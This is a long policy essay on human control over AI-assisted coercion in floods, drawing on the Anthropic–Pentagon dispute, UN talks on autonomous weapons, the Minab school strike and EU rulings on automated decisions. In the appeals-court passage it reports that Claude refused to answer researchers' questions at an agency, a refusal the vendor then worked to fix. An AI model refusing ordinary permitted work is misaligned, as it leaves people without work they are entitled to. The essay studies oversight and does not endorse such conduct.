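U.S. federal procurement rules bar agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental functions", which the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines as functions so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. These include using discretion to apply the government's authority in ways that significantly affect people's life, liberty or property. Gathering information for officials and giving them advice normally fall outside the definition. The proposal divides work between people and software much as these rules divide it between federal employees and contractors.

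A 2011 policy letter from the White House budget office tells agencies to consider whether a contractor's work is so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it effectively preempts the official's decision. A list of 400 households that an official signs within minutes would raise the same concern. The rules concern federal contracts, so they do not bind a city or address software as such. They also restrict who makes the decision more than who carries it out, since federal agencies pay private companies to run detention centers. The proposal requires people to do both the deciding and the physical act.

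The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by use, and its list of high-risk uses covers some of the work the proposal gives to software. The list includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, prioritize those dispatches, or triage emergency patients. Companies may sell these systems, but they must manage the risks, keep records and design for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses.

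The EU's lawmakers reasoned that these systems make decisions when people's lives and health are at stake. For rationing, this is a better approach than asking whether the systems coerce anyone. A designer who lets software allocate resources because allocation forces nobody would overlook the patient who waits too long for an ambulance. The software's list of households might also count as high-risk in Europe if it determined where the police went first.

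### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, fought publicly with the US military over a similar line. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told Anthropic in fall 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

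Anthropic's terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also lists simulation and operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. So Claude could help plan an attack but could not select and engage targets with no human involved, which is roughly where the proposal would draw the line.

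Amodei's reasons differ from the proposal's. He argues that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that proper guardrails do not yet exist, but he accepts that such weapons may one day be critical to national defense. His position could therefore change as the technology improves, whereas the proposal reserves coercion for people however good the software becomes.

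The ban on surveillance does not fit the sorting test. Software that compiles records forces nobody, and someone can delete the records, so the test would leave the work to software. Amodei objects that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The test does not account for this risk. To list 400 households well, a city might collect data on who is disabled and who has defied earlier orders, and it could later use the same data against people for other reasons. The city therefore needs separate limits on what data it collects and how long it keeps them.

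The government objected mainly to a company having a say in military decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in the chain of decisions. He later explained that the company had offered exceptions to its bans if the department called in real time to ask. The District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other restriction on operational decisions. Still, the objection to the phone call is strong. A sheriff should not have to ask a software vendor for permission during a flood, because voters can remove the sheriff but have no power over the vendor. Amodei accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

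After Anthropic refused the new terms, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On August 27 the California court struck down the designation under one of them. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but said the department was free to choose another vendor.

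On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority pointed to an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. It also held that this law does not require the supplier to have bad intentions, but the dissenting judge thought it does. The California court had described what seems to be the same incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The judges also disagreed about motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports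 that the majority traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy.

Both rulings stand for now, so the California injunction has not lifted the designation that the appeals court upheld (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

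Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he describes are broader than the two bans in the California court's account.

A city would be unwise to rely on a vendor to keep coercion in human hands. Anthropic's restrictions on the military were only promises in a contract, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model. A city council can specify in its own emergency law which acts a person must perform, so that residents can read the rule and a court can enforce it. The council should also ask vendors in advance which requests their software will refuse, because officials who discover a refusal eight hours into the flood will have little time to plan without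 the software.

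## Setting the standard: what the autonomous weapons debate offers

A law that allows only a person to order forced removals leaves open what that person has to do before ordering one. An official who signs a list of 400 households without reading it has complied. Critics of autonomous weapons faced the same problem in 2013. Governments were promising that people would always control their weapons, and the critics answered that the control had to be *meaningful*. Diplomats, soldiers and philosophers have argued about that word ever since, and a city can use much of what they worked out.

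### From a slogan to conditions

Article 36, a small British advocacy group, popularized the phrase "meaningful human control". Britain's government had said that its weapons would always remain under human control, and the group replied that this meant little until ministers explained what they counted as control. In a memo to diplomats later in 2013, the group suggested three requirements. The people responsible for an attack should know the target area, the likely effects and why the system proposed a particular object as a target. A person should have to take a positive action to start the attack. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the results. The group later added that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without clearly understanding the situation, has no real control.

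Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre worried that campaigners were asking for more control than soldiers have ever had. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), they pointed out that people have long used weapons without being able to see what they would hit. Their own standard requires an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained people to operate it. People can meet all three conditions well before the weapon finds its target.

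The roboticist Noel Sharkey was stricter. His *Staying in the Loop* (2016) ranks five arrangements by how much the person does. In the best one, she considers the target before starting any attack. In the second, a program offers her several targets and she chooses among them. In the third, the program picks a target and she approves it. In the fourth, she has a short time to veto its choice, and in the fifth she has no part. Sharkey rejected simple approval as well as the veto, because people tend to accept what a machine proposes. He would allow choosing from a list if the person could think about each target and was free to choose none. The flood software could be designed for approval or for choice. An official who sees 400 addresses above one "approve" button is only approving a list. She would have to choose if the software showed her the evidence on each house and marked none in advance.

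*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which Vincent Boulanin and colleagues wrote for a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, paid more attention to the operation as a whole. It proposed limits on what a weapon may attack, for how long and over what area. It also proposed controlling the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out, and making sure a person could intervene. These limits are easier to write into an order than a state of mind is, and the UN drafts contain several of them.

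### Tracking and tracing

The most developed philosophical account is Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person controls an action if the action comes from a process in her that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. The paper applies this idea to a whole system of people, machines and rules, and arrives at two conditions for meaningful human control.

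*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that the relevant people have in the circumstances. Suppose officials want to use force only where someone would otherwise probably drown, but the vendor trained its model on insurance claims. The software then ranks a large house with an expensive basement, whose owners sleep two floors up, above a cottage where an old man sleeps at ground level. Even if an official signs every order and the program works as the vendor built it, the system is responding to property values rather than danger. It would come closer to meeting the requirement if it ranked households by danger to life and removed the cottage from the list once the old man's daughter had driven him to her home.

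*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame her for those effects. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that their model overestimates the water behind a new embankment, but don't know that a city uses it for forced removals. The mayor knows that she will have to answer for the removals, but thinks the model's map is a survey of past floods. Together they understand everything the condition requires, but no single person does. A county hydrologist who has tested the model and expects to explain its mistakes to families would satisfy the condition.

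Neither condition requires anybody to approve anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow any number of devices between a person and the effects. An automatic barrier at an underpass could be under meaningful human control, while a signed removal list might not be. A city can use the two conditions to test its software and the office that runs it. They can't justify keeping a person at the coercive step, which has to rest on other reasons, such as the family's claim to an explanation and the possibility of refusal.

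Tracking is also difficult when people's reasons conflict. The city's residents have a strong reason to want the upstream levee breached, and the farmers have a strong reason to oppose it. Software cannot follow both, and officials were supposed to decide whose reasons should prevail.

### The American standard

The US Defense Department prefers the term "judgment". Its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari (2026), in a legal paper on how machines select targets, still cites the January 25, 2023 revision. The annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington research group, shows that the directive applies from design through use and also covers non-lethal force.

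Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the example of a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to a target a person picked. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", though the directive defines an operator as a person.

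Judgment is a looser requirement than control. A commander who understands a weapon, decides that it suits the situation and switches it on has used her judgment, even if the weapon then selects its own targets. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, American officials explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the situation. They also argued that computers do some tasks better than people.

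The flexibility makes room for defensive systems. The United States told the UN group that its definition is meant to describe ship-defense weapons such as Aegis and Phalanx, which it said navies had used for decades without controversy. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before troops receive it. The directive exempts from this approval some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, provided they select objects, not people, as targets. It also allows waivers in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch wanted the department to limit these waivers and make them public.

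"Appropriate" would be a poor word for a city to borrow, because a duty officer with nine seconds per household could tell herself that nine seconds is appropriate in a flood, and nobody could prove her wrong. A city would do well to copy the reviews before purchase and again before use, because a council that first examines the software during a flood has no time to reject it. The exemption for defensive systems is less useful to a city than it may seem, because it covers machines that shoot at missiles, while a removal list targets people.

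### The text that the UN group adopted

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, written by campaigners who follow the talks, criticized the convention's expert group for excluding the concept of human control from its 2019 report. By November 2024, the group's draft treated human control and judgment as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

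The most detailed version is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 18. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures for ensuring it. The term "context-appropriate" was a compromise. Earlier that year the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, had asked delegates whether the term meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system chose a target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*).

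At the final session, which began on August 31, 2026, the chair proposed to write "control and human judgment" instead. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records why delegates cared about the word order. Israel said people would tend to read the old phrase as continuous human control over the weapon, whereas humans can exercise judgment through design, planning and the decision to activate. Britain argued that human control is only one kind of control an army needs. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one if the text still made the human role clear. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked states at the same session to attach "human" to both nouns.

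The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a position between the two camps. It told delegates that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in each particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout the operation, because air defenses may have only seconds to respond. In March, the United States had refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*).

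The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, in a meeting that ran into the early hours of the next day. The chair and the American delegate both used the new word order when they described the report afterwards. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was not yet public. People who followed the negotiations have described much of what changed from the December draft, but their accounts do not establish the final wording of every limit.

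The fullest list of losses is in Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). It reports that the final text lost its references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it blames Russia and the United States among others. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that one limit had disappeared even before the session. Delegates' statements fill in some of the rest:

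| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics | Armenia welcomed the chain of command in the draft of September 3. The reference to ethics did not survive |
| Targets, time and area | Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and use only against military objects | The restriction to military objects had gone before the session. The chair's revision during the session dropped the number of engagements, which the ICRC asked him to restore |
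| Changing its own mission | No significant change to mission parameters without a person, including through real-time learning | Türkiye referred to a clause on mission parameters hours before adoption. France later listed limits on such changes among the absent elements |
| Deactivation | People can switch the weapon off in time, or it disables itself | States were still debating a clause during the session. The ICRC stressed that users only had to be able to switch the weapon off |

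France made its remark a week later at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. The chair, who called the result monumental, said the report does specify how people exercise control and judgment. Both may be right, since a general explanation can remain after particular measures are removed.

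The group's definition leaves room for weapons that attack a "specific group of targets", and the chair settled what that phrase means. In a statement hours before adoption, transcribed by the United Nations, he explained that it means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning the attack have determined themselves. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system is selecting the targets. By the same reasoning, a mayor who orders the removal of "every household where the model predicts a meter of water" has left the selection to the software. To make the selection herself, she would have to decide on particular households.

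### Two more years of talks

The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the text. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported negotiations. Austria, Brazil and five other countries asked the conference to begin negotiating rules (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). No state has committed itself to binding rules, and the expert group will work on an instrument through 2027 and 2028 before recommending whether it should be binding.

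Russia holds that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form. The United States praised the adopted paragraphs on control and judgment but opposed a binding agreement. It asked states to spend several more years working out how existing law applies and to share their practices voluntarily. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase. It also did not want the work to lead to a binding instrument.

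Austria said the September text fell well short of its expectations and criticized a few delegations for making fundamental changes at the last minute. It argued that more deliberation would settle nothing and that the text should go straight to negotiation. After the conference, the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that delay endangers civilians. In an earlier briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition also complained that the talks had come to focus on legal compliance at the expense of meaningful human control. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement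 and said a binding treaty was still possible.

Almost every government accepts that people must have some role, but governments disagree about what that role requires and who decides. A city will have the same argument with its own departments. A police chief may agree that humans should control removals but ask, as Russia does, to decide what that control involves. But a council can pass an ordinance by majority, and the ordinance can set numerical limits. The ICRC pointed out that even the disputed UN measures set no maximum area or duration.

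### What carries over to a flood

Most of the practical limits in the December draft would work in a flood. A removal order should name the households and the area, and expire, perhaps after six hours or when the forecast next changes. The chain of command is easy to copy because emergency law already names the official in charge. Police officers are easier to stop than missiles, since a dispatcher can call them back by radio. The last chance to stop the levee operation comes before the engineers start.

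The rule against a system changing its own mission matters even more in a flood, because forecasts change constantly. An official has to approve every household the software adds to the removal list and every street it adds to a curfew. The software should be free to reduce coercion without approval. If the predicted water level falls, it can suspend a removal and alert the official, who can reinstate it within a minute. A mistaken suspension could still leave a child in danger, so the alert has to reach somebody who will act on it.

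The city's rule should require predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, even though the UN text no longer includes them. An official can't answer a family's questions about a list if nobody can reconstruct how the software made it. The rule should also keep the idea of good faith. Singapore noted that the laws of war judge an attack by the effects people could expect beforehand and don't require perfect prediction. An approver who examined the evidence properly should be judged the same way if the river then behaves unusually.

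The permission to use force against a category of people does not carry over from war to emergencies. In war, a soldier may generally attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, without showing that any of them is about to hurt somebody. Nobody in a flood has a comparable status. The ICRC warns in its working paper that autonomous weapons against people would probably violate human rights law if police used them, because that law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. It also requires proportionality, precautions and accountability.

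This limits what an approver can decide in advance. Suppose the forecast for a house is perfect, but the woman who lives there is already packing and her sister will collect her in 20 minutes. Force is unnecessary, but the approver could not have known that when signing. Under the UN's 1990 principles on the use of force, police should try nonviolent means first as far as possible, so officers have to talk to her and offer her a ride. The approver can therefore only permit force, and the officer at the door must still judge whether it is necessary.

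A government can also violate human rights law by waiting too long to act. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to protect and warn residents of a town repeatedly threatened by mudslides. A city that fails to protect people from a flood because it is still perfecting its approval procedure may also be breaking the law. In the United States, these questions arise mainly under the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable seizures and protects due process.

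Another gap in the weapons text is that it would largely exclude decision-support tools. As the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains, the capacity to select a target without human intervention separates an autonomous weapon from a decision-support tool. Software that lists households and waits for a signature is decision support, even if the approver signs everything she sees. The most useful parts of the December draft for her are the less disputed ones on realistic testing, understandable screens, training in the system's limits and measures against automation bias.

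### A standard for an approver

A city could treat an approval as a human decision only when all of the following are true:

1. The approver holds the office that the law names. She knows that the decision is hers and that she will have to explain it.
2. She approves particular households, or one particular breach, within a stated area and until a stated time. She does not approve a category for the software to fill.
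3. She can say why the software recommends each act, how recent the evidence is and what would show that the recommendation is wrong. She also knows how often such recommendations have been wrong before.
4. She has reason to believe that milder measures will fail or come too late, and she leaves officers free to find otherwise at the door.
5. She has the time and the power to strike off a name, order a check or refuse.
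6. The software may suspend an act, but it cannot add a household, enlarge the area or extend the time without a new decision from her.
7. She can call the enforcers back until a moment that she and they both know beforehand.

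## Finding what the AI has settled before a person decides

An approver can hold the right office, take her time and sign for one particular levee, and still have very little left to decide. Before she sees the case, other people and the software have already chosen the data, the options, their order, the details on her screen and what will happen if she does nothing. These upstream choices can decide the outcome even if nobody is dishonest. The vendor's engineers make some of them years ahead, city staff make others when they set up the software, and the software makes the rest during the flood.

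### How the levee recommendation can decide itself

The software predicts overtopping by comparing the forecast river level with the height of the city's levee. Suppose it forecasts a peak of 8.2 meters and uses a levee height of 8 meters from a 2019 survey. Two summers ago the public works department raised the levee to 8.5 meters, but it recorded the work in its own maintenance files, which the software doesn't read. Even with a perfect river forecast, the breach would flood the farms unnecessarily. The approver sees a chart on which the river rises past a red line, and nothing on the chart shows her that the line should be half a meter higher.

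Even with the right data, her screen may offer only two options, breaching the levee or leaving it intact. With the same losses and the same even chance of overtopping as in the earlier example, breaching is better. Waiting two hours for a new gauge reading would halve the average loss compared with breaching. But she can't choose to wait, or to send a crew with sandbags to the lowest stretch of the levee, if the vendor never built in those options. She chooses to breach because it is the best option on the screen, and the farmers lose their land because the screen left out a better one.

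When software lists several places to breach a levee, somebody has to decide what makes one place better than another. Suppose a breach at the northern site would ruin fields and 30 cheap houses, worth $40 million together, and a breach at the southern site would ruin $55 million worth of warehouses where nobody lives. Ranking the sites by property damage puts the northern one first, while ranking them by homes lost puts the southern one first. An official who would never say that warehouses matter more than 30 families' homes may approve the northern breach because it is at the top of the list. In a 2007 experiment, Bing Pan and colleagues secretly rearranged Google's search results, and students tended to click near the top even when better results were further down. Clicking on a poor search result does little harm, so an official deciding about a levee may be more careful than the students.

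The screen can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the software runs its forecast 50 times with slightly different rainfall, and in 25 of the runs the river stays below the crest. If the screen shows only one run in which the river overtops, a flood looks certain to the approver when the forecast gives it an even chance. She may question a number on the screen, but she is unlikely to ask about runs she doesn't know exist. Printing a confidence figure beside the forecast helps only if the figure is right. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that in 2021 was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its own confidence at 90 percent.

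The default is what happens if she does nothing. If the software books the excavators for four o'clock and the crew will dig unless she cancels, the city has a human on the loop, whatever its ordinance calls the arrangement. A default can also be the option that takes less effort, as when approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation. In a 2003 online experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When donation was the default, 82 percent agreed, compared with 42 percent when they had to sign up. Those choices were hypothetical. A real approver has more reason to resist the default, but she also has less time and is short of sleep.

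A mayor's aide makes the same five kinds of choice whenever he writes her a briefing. But the mayor can ask him what he left out, and she probably knows his habits. Software applies one vendor's choices to every levee and household in every city that bought it, and the people who made those choices may be impossible to reach at night. It also works so fast that staff may stop preparing other briefings to compare with its own.

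### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, after people had approved it as a target. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a September Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of how this happened. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

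Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. In the weeks after the strike, Military Times reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, and one early Iranian figure was 175.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and the two had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The school had its own website, but the American target database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

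One American analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the main database, so the note never reached the people choosing targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes earlier reporting, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

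Before the war, someone entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification. Maven is Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps officers plan strikes. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. Military Times reports that Anthropic's model Claude, which was built into Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. It is not publicly known whether Claude did either for the school.

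The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Staff had spent hours preparing target lists in past conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. The New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, adds that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving only days to assess and approve the targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders normally all take part in such a review. The officials said that confidence in the site's classification stayed high at each stage.

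Two further checks might have helped. Central Command, which ran the operation, had a team that studied the risk to civilians. The Pentagon had cut that team from ten people to one, and nobody from it looked at the site. Its review was customary but not required, and it is unclear whether it would have exposed the mistake. Commanders could also have asked for a check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether they did.

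In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target at Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people make the final decision about what to strike. Even if that was true at Minab, the lawmakers' question remains open, because someone can approve a target without finding out whether it is still a naval base.

A UN fact-finding mission went further than the leaks and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. It also reports that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander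 was at the site. It is unclear how that fits with the account of an outdated record. The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in June that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. In October, unnamed sources said that senior officials meant to hold it until after the November elections, though the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On November 26, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased.

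### Where the mistake came from and why it survived

Two weeks after the strike, when many people were blaming AI, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that a fixed compound like the one in Minab would have come from a list people had compiled over decades. Analysts either missed the school or failed to record it. Albergotti thinks an AI system probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because an internet search could have turned up the school.

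The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later also blamed outdated intelligence, but added that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven. These people expected the software to flag old or inconsistent information, though nobody seems to know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

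These accounts could all be true. Albergotti's sources explain the error in the database, Bloomberg's explain the failure to catch it, and Palantir describes the job it thinks it had. If they are all right, some of the staff relied on Palantir's software for a check the company had never agreed to provide. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that look for signs that a target is invalid, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. So the check was probably feasible, although nobody has shown that it would have saved the school.

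These accounts are all hard to check. Bloomberg's officials spoke anonymously and could share only part of the inquiry's findings, people who built or used the Pentagon's AI have a reason to defend it, and Palantir has a contract to protect. Until the Pentagon publishes its evidence, any estimate of how much Maven contributed is a guess.

The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the walls and play markings were already there. If so, the reviewers may have looked at a picture of a school and seen a base because the entry beside it identified a base. Albergotti makes the more charitable point that people who did not compare new images with older ones had little reason to doubt the record. In either case, the old classification largely determined the decision.

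### What more time would have changed

If one person had to approve 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, she would have 86 seconds for each. Ten people splitting the targets would have more than 14 minutes for each. These figures only illustrate the pace. Many people handled the American targets over several days before the first missile was launched, and the Minab site had been on file for years. Nobody has published how long any reviewer spent on it.

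Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that people reviewing AI-assisted targets generally have very little time and that mistakes will follow. At Minab, more time might have changed nothing, since spending 14 minutes on a wrong database entry probably wouldn't reveal the error. But 86 seconds is about enough to search for the building's name online. The reviewers apparently had no reason to try, or thought another person or system had already done it.

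A similar dispute concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army knew the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. They also said officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

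In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the 20-second claim is probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote that relies on a single 2024 newspaper report, and they leave the wider controversy aside. The footnote is enough to make 20 seconds doubtful as a description of normal practice, but it doesn't refute the officers, who may have been describing what they saw in one unit or at one stage of the war.

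If Kahn and colleagues are right, the confidence level the commanders accepted beforehand mattered more than the length of any review, because it determined how many people the system wrongly marked. The city's removal list works in the same way. If the software lists every household with at least a 60 percent chance of a meter of water, the list may have 400 entries, but raising the cutoff to 80 percent may reduce it to 250. A programmer who has never met the mayor may set that cutoff, and so decide whether police go to the other 150 homes.

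But if the 20-second figure is accurate, what the officers did with the time is as troubling as how little they had. Confirming that a target is a man can expose one kind of mistake, but it can't show whether he belongs to an armed group. A flood official's check that each listed address exists would be about as useful.

### When a score counts as the decision

European judges have had to rule on whether a decision counts as human because a person takes the last step. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The company told her the score and outlined its method in general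 terms, but kept secret how it weighted the information it used. It said it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case, C-634/21, that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. A lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it, and SCHUFA could refuse to explain because it had supposedly decided nothing. Similarly, if a family asks why officers came to its house, the mayor could say he doesn't know how the software produced its result, and the software company could say it didn't make the decision.

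Two weeks later, Austria's highest administrative court applied this reasoning to a public office. The Austrian employment service had planned to use software that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had ruled that the decisions were not automated because counselors made the final decision. The higher court set aside that ruling because the estimate might largely determine what the counselors did.

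The Court of Justice added to the right to an explanation in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of how the assessment used personal data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might help. The flood software could give a family such an explanation, for instance that their house would have stayed off the list if its ground floor had been half a meter higher.

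These rulings would not settle the flood case even in Europe. They concern decisions about people that use personal data, so they might apply to the household list but are unlikely to apply to the river forecast behind the breach. The GDPR lets national law authorize automated decisions with suitable safeguards, and police work comes under separate rules. The SCHUFA judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An official who follows the list in 398 of 400 cases may be deferring to it, or the list may be very good, and knowing what else she looked at would help more than the percentage in telling which.

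### Reviewers who share a source

Five reviewers who each miss half of all mistakes would together miss about one in 32 if their errors were independent. If all five look up the same outdated entry, they will probably all miss the same mistake. A human check therefore adds little protection against bad data when the approver sees only the data that caused the machine's error. A second AI system that reads the same database has the same weakness. A clerk who compares the entry with an online map may do better than either.

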